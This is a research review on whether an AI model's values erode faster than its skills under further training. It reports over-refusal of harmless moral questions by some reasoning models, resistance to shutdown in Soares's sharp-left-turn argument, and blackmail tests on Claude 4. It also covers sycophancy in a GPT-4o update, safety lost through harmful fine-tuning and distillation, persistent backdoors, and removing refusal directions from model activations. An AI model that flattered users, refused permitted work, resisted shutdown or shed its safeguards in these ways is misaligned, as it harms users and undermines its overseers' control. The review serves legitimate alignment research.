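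Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that they can't attribute this protection to the good traits. In most of their experiments, they compared the trait-trained model with one that had the same amount of standard RL. Here the comparison model had no RL at all, so the difference could come from the other 95 per cent of the data. Long RL training on almost anything might make some kinds of good behaviour harder to change. A fair control would apply the same harmful fine-tuning to the model trained only with standard RL.

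Even the larger falls may not mean the model lost the values for good. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, OpenAI researchers reversed most of the misbehaviour with only a few dozen training updates. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not report a similar repair.

Khursheed and colleagues found almost no extreme emergent misalignment after either kind of RL. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Khursheed and colleagues used RL instead of supervised examples of bad advice, trained different models, and in their first experiment penalised bad behaviour outside the trigger.

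### Training against a skill

In the medical tests, training also opposed something closer to a skill. HealthBench uses criteria written by physicians to score medical answers for quality as well as safety, so a high score requires medical competence as well as good intentions. Both versions of OpenAI's model did much worse on it after learning to give bad advice. Someone could cite this result as evidence that skills are fragile, just as others cite lost refusals as evidence that values are.

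But the model may still have known the right answers. It had learned a disposition to give bad advice, and a low score could come from that or from lost medical knowledge. A test of plain medical facts after the fine-tuning would have helped to separate the two. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured science, maths and programming skills only before the harmful fine-tuning.

The other two experiments never trained against a skill. Training never rewarded gpt-oss-20b for wrong science answers, for example, so its slight dip in science and sharp rise in harmful answers don't show whether its skill or its values would last longer under equal pressure. A fairer experiment would reward wrong answers to one kind of maths problem as heavily as harmful answers to one kind of request.

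A model in that experiment would probably quickly learn to give wrong answers. It might still solve the same problems when they came in another form, much as the clerks could still recite a charter they no longer followed. In that case, training would change how a model uses its knowledge but leave the knowledge in place, in mathematics as well as with rules.

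## What developers have seen in released models

Companies rarely change only one thing when they update a model. They may change the data, the rewards and the base model together, usually without a control model. Released models are therefore poor evidence about why a value faded or lasted, but they show what happens at full scale under the rewards that companies use.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

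In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published a longer account of how that feedback entered the training.

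OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which score an answer for things like correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

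Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 2 points lower on the button signal. If the main signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.7 points (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2). If its share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, although the main signal's scores have not changed.

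Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's chat and personality as well as skills such as maths and coding, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It had tests for some other dispositions, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

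The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The April version probably lacked restraint because it was trained on a different mix of rewards, not because it forgot restraint it had learned earlier. OpenAI says it starts again from a base model, and if it did so here, the April version had no earlier restraint to lose. The rollback doesn't show that lost restraint can be recovered, because OpenAI restored the old model.

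### Reasoning models and the chat models behind them

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers often make one by training a chat model further. When both versions are public, outsiders can compare them.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reasoning models with five chat models, all with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In its summary, accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 49.8 to 70.8 per cent, while a score for resisting harmful requests fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

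The safety comparison is weaker evidence that skills outlast values than it looks, because some of the reasoning models may never have learned to refuse. It compares chat models with reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its large model R1, using about 800,000 samples. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek built the 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, not from the ordinary chat models, and documented no safety training for them. Similarly, Claude 4's safety training had barely covered agent tasks.

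The results for other values depended heavily on how developers had taught the model to reason. The table gives the average percentages for each method on prompts that didn't encourage bad behaviour.

| Test | Chat models | SFT on reasoning | RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity when continuing offensive text | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9 | 4.5 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
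| Correct moral judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 15.8 | 32.0 |

The SFT models failed here too, but by refusing too much. They refused most of the harmless moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to tell a frightened little brother that the dentist would hurt. In a privacy test, models were given people's email addresses and other details, along with examples of declining to repeat them. The chat models still leaked the details 22 per cent of the time, the SFT models 83 per cent and the distilled models 5 per cent. Kini and colleagues' summary shows one training method for each value, usually the one with the worst result, so these differences are easy to miss.

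They suspect that a model's values deteriorate when it drifts far from its chat version. They measured this drift with KL divergence, which predicted lost skills in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. On questions about the news, the smallest SFT model diverged by 294, compared with 8 for the RL model and 12 for the distilled one, and the SFT models did worst. But on toxicity prompts, the RL and distilled models diverged about equally (346 and 357), even though average toxicity was 14 points above the chat models' level for RL and only 3 points above for distillation.

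The history of one larger pair is clearer. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Llama responded safely to unsafe requests before and after distillation, and ran the same tests on three other models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Policy violations | Cyberattacks | Unsafe code | Phishing |
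|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B distilled from R1 | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The distilled Llama was less safe on all four tests. It had also become more skilled at causing harm. In the phishing test, a model tries to trick another model over several messages, and a grader scores its technique from 0 to 5. Llama's score rose from 1.61 to 1.96. Fewer refusals can't explain much of that rise, because the original Llama held back in only 4 per cent of conversations.

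DeepSeek-R1 did better than V3 on policy violations but worse on cyberattacks and unsafe code. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3 overall. But DeepSeek trained R1 from V3's base model, not the finished chat model, so neither result measures how reasoning training affects a model that has already learned to refuse.

The high scores for o3-mini show that a model can reason well and still refuse. Developers of open models may have left refusal out of the later training. *OpenThoughts* (2025), the paper on the OpenThinker models, reports that SFT on reasoning, done without safety data, made Qwen 2.5 models less safe. In controlled fine-tuning, a few hundred safety examples prevented most of this kind of loss.

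### Admitting that a question has no answer

Reasoning training can also make a model less likely to abstain when it can't answer a question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions for *AbstentionBench*, including maths problems from which they had removed necessary information. They tested the distilled Llama and s1.1 32B, a reasoning model made from the chat version of Qwen 2.5 32B. Both abstained less often than the chat models they came from, by 24 per cent on average. Accuracy on answerable maths and science problems generally rose.

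The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. They may have kept the ability to recognize unanswerable questions but lost some of the tendency to point them out. The evidence is weaker for s1.1, because its training encourages it to question its reasoning, and it does so even on problems it can solve.

Part of the effect comes from how long a model reasons. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer without changing its weights, its accuracy rose, but it abstained even less often on one set of maths problems. Both reasoning and chat models abstained more often when a system prompt described when to do so, so training had not erased the behaviour.

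The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, which gives a rare chance to track a value during training. SFT and DPO made the models abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question. The final stage, RL that rewarded verifiably correct maths answers and instruction-following, made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward caused this drop, because it favours clear-cut answers. If so, the models learned from the new reward to answer, rather than passively forgetting to abstain. Abstention on questions with missing details, however, had already fallen sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

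### Rising scores from o3 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI's models have improved on some values while becoming more capable. Jagadeesh and colleagues scored a series of these models on seven of the study's fifteen beneficial traits, using realistic conversations in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. The overall score rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Corrigibility and "metacognitive transparency" remained relatively weak. Corrigibility here means that a model accepts correction or shutdown and doesn't manipulate people to protect its goals. Metacognitive transparency means that it shows its assumptions, doubts and corrections clearly enough for a person to check them.

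Developers train values again in every generation of models. The rising scores therefore show that this repeated training works, but not that values would last without it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues' training experiment gives some idea of how much it matters to maintain traits during RL. The model whose RL included trait data scored 0.607 on the seven traits, compared with 0.406 for a model that had only standard RL. Its corrigibility score was 0.468, compared with 0.264 for the other model. It was also better at graduate-level science and software engineering.

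They then used the same trait conversations but rewarded only general helpfulness. This produced no significant improvement on ten other tests of alignment and health advice, whereas rewarding the traits had improved results on seven of them. The improvement therefore came from rewarding good behaviour rather than from the conversations themselves. The experiment does not show whether standard RL erodes the traits or just fails to teach them.

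A model's average alignment score can also rise while one value declines. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how 33 alignment tests ranked 13 OpenAI models. The average correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings, and it fell to 0.063 after they adjusted for capability. Improvement on one test is therefore weak evidence of improvement on another, and some of the shared improvement may come from greater capability.

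Anthropic has reported similar progress. *Overview*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the rate of destructive actions as 0.8 per cent, down from 25 per cent two generations earlier. These figures also come from finished models, so they can't show whether a value weakened partway through training and then recovered.

### Habits passed on through training data

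Developers often use one model's outputs to train the next, so a disposition can pass to a new model even if nobody means to teach it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports, for example, that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful style, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its uses of the word. In 76 per cent of the datasets the company checked, the reward meant to encourage that style tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

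The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the model also mentioned goblins more often without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI had retired in March 2026, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to keep the creatures out of its output.

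A fondness for goblins is a disposition, though hardly a value, and it persisted after the feature that produced it was gone. This doesn't prove that the data alone carried it over to GPT-5.5. That model's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the old reward may have acted on it directly.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that today's choices about how models behave could persist in much more powerful ones. Companies save successful answers and reasoning from one model and train its successor on them. This material may pass on values as well as skills, even though companies select it for being correct. In experiments Forethought cites, a student model picked up its teacher's intentions from data that included no case of the teacher acting on them. Later models may also learn from what people write online about how Claude or ChatGPT behaves.

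The essay's other reasons for expecting values to persist involve people. Rewriting a company's rules for its models requires agreement from many teams, and customers build software that assumes a model will refuse certain requests. Users also get attached to models, which made it hard for OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. These pressures would preserve a value because people keep choosing to train it into models, even if it would easily fade otherwise.

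Forethought is unsure how strongly models inherit traits through data. It expects that developers can train away a narrow habit they notice, but thinks broad attitudes could be much harder to change quickly.

A model trained on another model's outputs can also inherit a value that replaces its own. On the unsafe-code test, the Llama model's safety rate fell from 70.4 to 43.2 per cent after it trained on samples from R1, whose own rate was 49.6 per cent. It may have picked up R1's readiness to comply as well as forgetting some of its own refusals. Copying R1 can't be the whole explanation, though, because on policy violations the distilled model was less safe than both R1 and the original Llama.

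## Explanations from how behaviour is stored in the network

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed several explanations in which values are fragile because of where or how a network stores them. They developed most of these to explain why further training can make models stop refusing requests. To explain the wider evidence, the same ideas must also account for the values and backdoors that survived further training, and for the skills that didn't, such as the base-7 multiplication that Sheikh's models lost in twenty updates.

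### The first few words of a refusal

Aligned models tend to refuse in stock phrases. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96 per cent of the time. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly teaches a model to open with such phrases. The rest of the refusal then follows from pretraining, because text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions. The paper calls this shallow alignment.

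To test the idea, the researchers started the answers of base models, which had no safety training, with the opening words of a refusal. With "I apologize, but I cannot" as the opening, Llama 2 7B's harm rate fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent and Gemma 7B's from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. The researchers also compared each base model with its aligned version, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

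A little arithmetic shows how such a model can still look safe. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Suppose training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but changes nothing after that token. The model then never gives the answer in an ordinary test, even if it would always complete the answer when given the first token. Llama 2 7B Chat was a less extreme case. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully about half the time.

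Fine-tuning can quickly undo such shallow training. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the training signal was strongest at the first few tokens. The harm rate rose from 1.5 to 22.4 per cent after two updates and to 87.9 per cent after six.

If the opening matters this much, keeping it stable should preserve refusals. A test of this prediction used a fine-tuning method that strongly restrains changes to the first five tokens and only weakly restrains changes to later ones. The table gives harm rates in per cent.

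| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, plain | Llama 2, opening protected | Gemma, plain | Gemma, opening protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | – | 1.8 | – |
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Maths problems | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The protected models learned the harmless tasks nearly as well as the others. The one clear exception was Llama's maths score, which was 37.4 per cent instead of 41.7.

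The prediction held up well for Llama, but the Gemma columns show a limit to the account, because harmless fine-tuning barely affected Gemma even though its alignment was shallow too. Shallow alignment may make refusals easy to break, but it doesn't determine whether harmless data will break them. The maths results also support this. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B reached a harm rate of only 3.3 per cent here, against 66 per cent for the version that Alssum and colleagues aligned themselves. Some of that gap may come from differences in the tests and training settings, and some from how thorough the original safety training was.

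Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why safety training stays near the surface. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict most of what follows, so the later tokens have little left to teach it. Suppose the base model gives every later token a probability of at least 1 − ε. They prove that the gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then smaller than

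C · √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights affect the model's scores for each token. With ε at 0.01, the limit is about 0.14 C. In two Llama models, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens, but to somewhere around 0.5, not 0.99. With ε at 0.5 the limit is simply C, which guarantees no reduction at all. The measurements support the general idea, but the proof describes a much more predictable kind of text.

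*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to next-token training, whichever alignment method a developer uses. Neither explanation applies only to moral behaviour. Any habit a model settles in its opening words should be equally vulnerable, such as the habit of reasoning before answering, which Sheikh's models lost while keeping the skill behind it. A long calculation has to be right throughout, so changing the opening may stop a model from using the skill without removing it.

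The depth of alignment also depends on the training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When the first ten tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the new version continued it harmfully 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 51.5 per cent for the original. It also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, as the account predicts, though fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo that safety.

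More recent methods produce deeper changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged version of DPO suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that they differ from the base model throughout their answers to safety prompts but very little on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but its method moves the change to a stage where the model assesses the conversation before replying. These are measurements of depth, and a deep change could still fade in later training.

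Even when a model's refusals are shallow, it may have deeper knowledge of what is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal marking a response as harmful becomes clearer as the response goes on. The signal is clearest when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. So a model can have the information it needs to stop and still continue.

### One direction, or three per cent of the weights

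Other findings suggest that refusal needs little of the network. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction, a particular pattern of change across a model's activations, controlled refusal in each chat model they studied. Removing this direction made the models give unsafe answers to harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

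Boyi Wei and colleagues found something similar in 2024. Removing a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3 per cent had almost no effect (cited in Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*).

If refusal depends on so little, fine-tuning that weakens refusal should visibly disturb that small part. Asif and Amiri followed a small set of refusal directions while they trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests activated these directions less and less, and the directions themselves shifted. The researchers also measured how much of each change in the activations fell along them:

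interference = (size of the change along the refusal directions) / (size of the whole change)

This share rose sharply, and all the measures changed in step with the harm rate. Asif and Amiri conclude that generic forgetting can't fully explain the loss. But training on ten harmful examples directly opposes refusal, so some change in the refusal directions is to be expected. To show that refusal is a special case, researchers would need to track the directions behind a skill that the same training doesn't target.

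A narrow control should also be easy to restore, and it often is. Zhang and colleagues repaired three models with a single carefully chosen refusal, and Vetter and colleagues corrected misaligned models almost completely by adjusting one internal feature. The control's small size therefore helps explain why refusal disappears easily and why it is often suppressed rather than erased.

Later work complicates this picture. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal occupies cones of up to five dimensions, and that every direction within them can control it. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates recognising harm from refusing. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful. In these cases the disposition to refuse fails before the skill of recognising harm, but the cause is a prompt,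 not further training.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for eleven sets of prompts that a model might decline, including dangerous requests, questions with missing details and requests for things a model can't do. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, typical pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, and a few scored close to 0. Yet strengthening any of these directions made a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

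Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing dangerous requests but still declined 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete, unclear or impossible. So "refusal" covers several habits that share a common component. This could help explain why fine-tuning in CapTrack made Gemma decline far more incomplete prompts, although other studies found that fine-tuning made models refuse less.

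*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the idea that safety is stored in its own directions in the weights. It identified the directions in which alignment had changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models most. These directions had a strong effect in both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, whereas directions specific to safety should matter more in harmful fine-tuning. Keeping only the part of an update that lay along them improved maths more than keeping an equally large part along random directions, and in harmful fine-tuning it increased harm more.

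The team then fine-tuned on a mixture of maths and harmful examples and removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the maths score, with no sign that the removal had affected harmfulness selectively. The updates from maths and from harmful data also overlapped more with each other than the harmful updates did with the alignment directions.

Asif and Amiri's method protects refusal directions with little loss of performance on the new task. Their success seems to contradict the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, but the two teams studied different directions. Ponkshe and colleagues examined those in which a model changes or varies most, while Asif and Amiri used directions that researchers had found by their effect on refusal. A direction can control refusal and still account for very little of the total variation. The tests therefore do not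 establish the broader conclusion that no linear subspace captures safety.

Access to facts can evidently depend on as narrow a part of a model as values such as refusal do. Palit and colleagues undid one direction of change in each of a model's weight matrices, which brought back most of the facts it had lost.

### Elasticity and the size of the dataset

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned from its largest body of data, a tendency the paper calls elasticity. Models are trained on far more pretraining data than alignment data, so further training should weaken alignment before it weakens the behaviour learned in pretraining.

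Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, and training minimises the same quantity. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so datasets compete for its capacity. Suppose a model has learned a large dataset D₁ and a small one D₂, and then receives a little new data. The central theorem is

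dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses each dataset, l is the amount of new data relative to D₂, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". The model's grip on the small dataset therefore loosens about k times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer one stretches less:

|D₁| × (change in KL divergence from D₁) ≈ |D₂| × (change in KL divergence from D₂)

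If a model is trained on a million pretraining documents and 1,000 safety examples, fine-tuning that raises its divergence from the pretraining data by 0.001 should raise its divergence from the safety data by about 1. With 100,000 safety examples, the rise would be only 0.01.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The data must follow a particular statistical distribution, a requirement that Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. The theorem also treats all the datasets as if the model compressed them together, so the order of training makes no difference, whereas Feng and colleagues found that order matters a good deal. In addition, the paper defines the normalised rate γ so that a higher value means better compression, but the text and the argument make sense only if it means worse compression.

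In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. They did this with safe then unsafe answers, and with positive then negative film reviews. In both cases, the models trained on the most examples of the first behaviour initially scored highest on it, but their scores fell fastest and ended up below the rest. The fall slowed as training continued, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models nearing their pretrained state. The initial fall was steeper in larger Qwen models, and in versions of a small open model that had received more pretraining.

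A cheerful tone in film reviews has no moral content, yet it behaved like safety in the experiment, so the measured effect isn't specific to values. The models with the most safety training lost it fastest, which fits poorly with the spring equation, where more safety data should make safety harder to remove. The second round of training directly opposed the first, so these results don't show that a model reverts to its earlier behaviour without training that pushes it there.

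Fine-tuning also does not always return a model to its earlier behaviour. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests used by Qi and colleagues. After six updates on harmful examples, the chat version gave them to 87.9 per cent. Its behaviour had become closer to the new data than the base model's was, although part of the difference may be that chat models write more usable answers.

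Elasticity predicts that a model will first lose whatever it learned from the least data. The evidence is mixed, and what the later data teaches matters as well as the amount of data. The prediction fits the rapid loss of base-7 multiplication and the alignment documents of Tice and colleagues, whose effect lasted best in the model that saw the most of them. It doesn't fit the trading clerks of Baines and colleagues, where 164 conflicting examples could outweigh a billion tokens about the charter. Nor does it fit the backdoors of Boisvert and colleagues, which came from a modest amount of fine-tuning and hardly faded.

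### Curvature and alignment collapse

Springer and colleagues ask why harmless fine-tuning damages safety. If safety depends on a few directions among billions, such fine-tuning should almost always miss them. A random update in n dimensions has, on average, a fraction d/n of its squared length in any given d-dimensional subspace. With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in a million.

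Their answer is that an update can start out safe and curve into danger. They begin with the cost of moving. Let Δθ be the change in the weights and F the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the model's answers respond to small changes in each direction. For small changes, the loss of alignment is approximately

loss ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

This loss is itself a KL divergence, measured on safety prompts, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured theirs on the new task.

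The theory applies when three conditions hold. First, sensitivity must be concentrated in a small subspace, so that changing the weights within it has a large effect and changing them elsewhere has almost none. Second, the fine-tuning gradient g must start almost at right angles to that subspace. Third, the gradient must turn towards the subspace during training, at a rate of at least γ.

The next step is to follow the path of the weights. After a short training time t,

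Δθ ≈ −t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

The first term is the initial direction, which by assumption hardly touches the sensitive subspace. The second comes from the bending of the path, because ∇g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The weights therefore enter the sensitive subspace by an amount that grows as γt²/2. The loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as

½ · (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

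Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. A developer might see almost no change for a while and then a sudden failure.

The proof has a gap. Springer and colleagues approximate the loss with a formula whose error can be as large as a constant times t³. Early in training t is small, so t³ is larger than t⁴. If the constants on both terms are 1 and t is 0.1, the lower bound on the loss is 0.0001 − 0.001, which is negative, so the proof doesn't guarantee any loss. A tighter bound on the error might be enough to prove the law, but the published proof doesn't include one.

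The evidence for the conditions is also incomplete. To test whether sensitivity is concentrated, the team built approximate Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 active directions, however many the network really has. The paper also notes that neural networks generally show this pattern, so it may not be specific to safety.

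Training doesn't always seem to start at right angles to the sensitive subspace. Asif and Amiri found growing interference with refusal directions from only ten harmful examples, though they studied activations instead of weights. The theory has a simpler case for training that moves into the sensitive subspace immediately, in which the loss grows with t². The bending rate γ distinguishes the theory, but the team didn't measure it because that takes too much computation in a large model.

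Researchers fine-tuned two small models on several datasets and scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows some of the results.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen 3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
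| 100 bad medical answers | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Llama with LoRA showed no damage from fine-tuning on the summaries or the maths, although the paper describes such damage as unavoidable. The Qwen runs used twice the learning rate of the Llama runs, which may explain some of Qwen's larger losses.

The team then measured how much each fine-tuned model had moved along the sensitive directions. This overlap mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. The overlap depends only on where a model ended up, so it can't be used to tell whether the path there was curved or straight. The experiments also didn't track the damage over time, which a test of the t⁴ law would require.

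The theory predicts that protecting a fixed set of directions will fail, because the path bends and the sensitive directions shift, while protection that keeps adjusting might work. The results of Alssum and colleagues fit this prediction. Elastic Weight Consolidation, which relies on a fixed estimate of which weights matter, protected refusals far less well than A-GEM, which corrects every update. However, Asif and Amiri also kept harm rates low while protecting fixed directions taken from the original model, so fixed protection can evidently work if it covers the right directions.

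The mathematics is not specific to safety. Springer and colleagues define a "skill" as any set of ideal responses, and refusing harmful requests is one example. The same equations would apply to French grammar if it depended on a few sharply sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues suggest that alignment is unusually fragile in this respect, but they measured sensitivity only on safe answers and did not test any ordinary ability for comparison.

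### How far skill and disposition come apart

All these accounts raise the question of whether training can change a disposition without changing the skills around it. One exploratory experiment tested this by teaching models two tasks, each with its own answering style. For example, a model might learn to look up values in tables, answering in bold type, and to recall recent news facts, answering in plain type. The researchers then asked for each task in the other style. If the skill was separate from the style, the model should do each task equally well in either one.

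On the easier tasks, switching between bold and plain type, or between a hesitant and a confident tone, reduced gpt-oss-120b's performance little or not at all on the news facts and only slightly more on the tables. These skills were new or nearly new to the model, so the result is more informative than a test of abilities from pretraining.

The separation was weaker where the manner of answering helped the model do the task. A model that had learned the news facts while reasoning step by step did worse when it had to answer at once, even though recalling a fact shouldn't require reasoning. Chess puzzles, the hardest task, also showed a substantial gap between the practised and unpractised manners, even when these were bold and plain type. The gap widened after about 5,000 training steps, when performance in the unpractised manner began to fall. The chess answers were also longer, so difficulty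 may not be the cause.

The way a model answered sometimes became tied to the task as well. Some models followed the request to switch less and less often, and the researchers discarded results once a model complied less than half the time. This resembles the blackmail tests on Claude 4, where good behaviour learned in chats did not carry over to agent tasks. Training may tie a disposition to the kind of task in which the model learned it.

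The experiment suggests that a skill can easily outlast a change of disposition when the two are largely unrelated. However, a typeface is very different from honesty, and the experiment changed the prompt instead of training the models further. Refusal and maths also seem largely unrelated, since A-GEM preserved one with little harm to the other. Admitting that a question has no answer is probably different, because a model has to reason well to notice that something is missing.

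## Explanations from what later training rewards

Explanations based on how a model stores what it learns apply almost as well to skills as to values, so they don't easily explain why one would outlast the other. Other explanations are based on what later training rewards. After a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests and tell the truth, developers keep rewarding it for correct maths and working code, and few of those tasks involve refusal or honesty. Skills may last because later training keeps exercising them.

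### Many tasks, the same skills

The best-known argument of this kind predates nearly all the experiments. Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that once an AI's skills begin to work far outside its training, its alignment will fail to keep up. He calls this moment a "sharp left turn".

Soares argues that almost any demanding task teaches a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. That structure doesn't determine the system's goals. A good planner can plan for almost any goal, and Soares sees no similar force moving its goals towards the ones its developers want. A capable planner also has a reason to get around some restraints, such as its training to accept shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on.

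His main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms instead of starting to eat and have sex in order to spread their genes. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, quotes Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that training corrects a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but a wrong goal can fit every training case and never be corrected.

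Soares was writing about new situations, and only part of his argument applies to further training. If later tasks keep teaching the same general skills, they will repair any damage to those skills but not damage to values. A lack of correction doesn't change values by itself, though, so the argument predicts that they will fade only if something also damages them.

Restatements of the argument published in 2026 offer a reason why further training might damage values more than skills. Training tasks rarely reward exactly what their designers intend. An AI that pauses to ask whether a calculus problem is worth solving will earn slightly less reward than one that just solves it, and raters who like agreeable answers may teach a model to be agreeable at the expense of sincerity. Such mistakes do less harm to skills. If a developer means to train a model on weather records but loads the Spanish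 Wikipedia instead, the model still learns something useful.

A skilled model can also catch some of its own mistakes. If it has learned from flawed data that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2, a program that depends on the answer will eventually fail, and the model can trace the fault. But if it has learned to be kind while also making users dependent on it, this won't cause a program to fail. The model may notice the tendency, but it will judge it by the values it already has.

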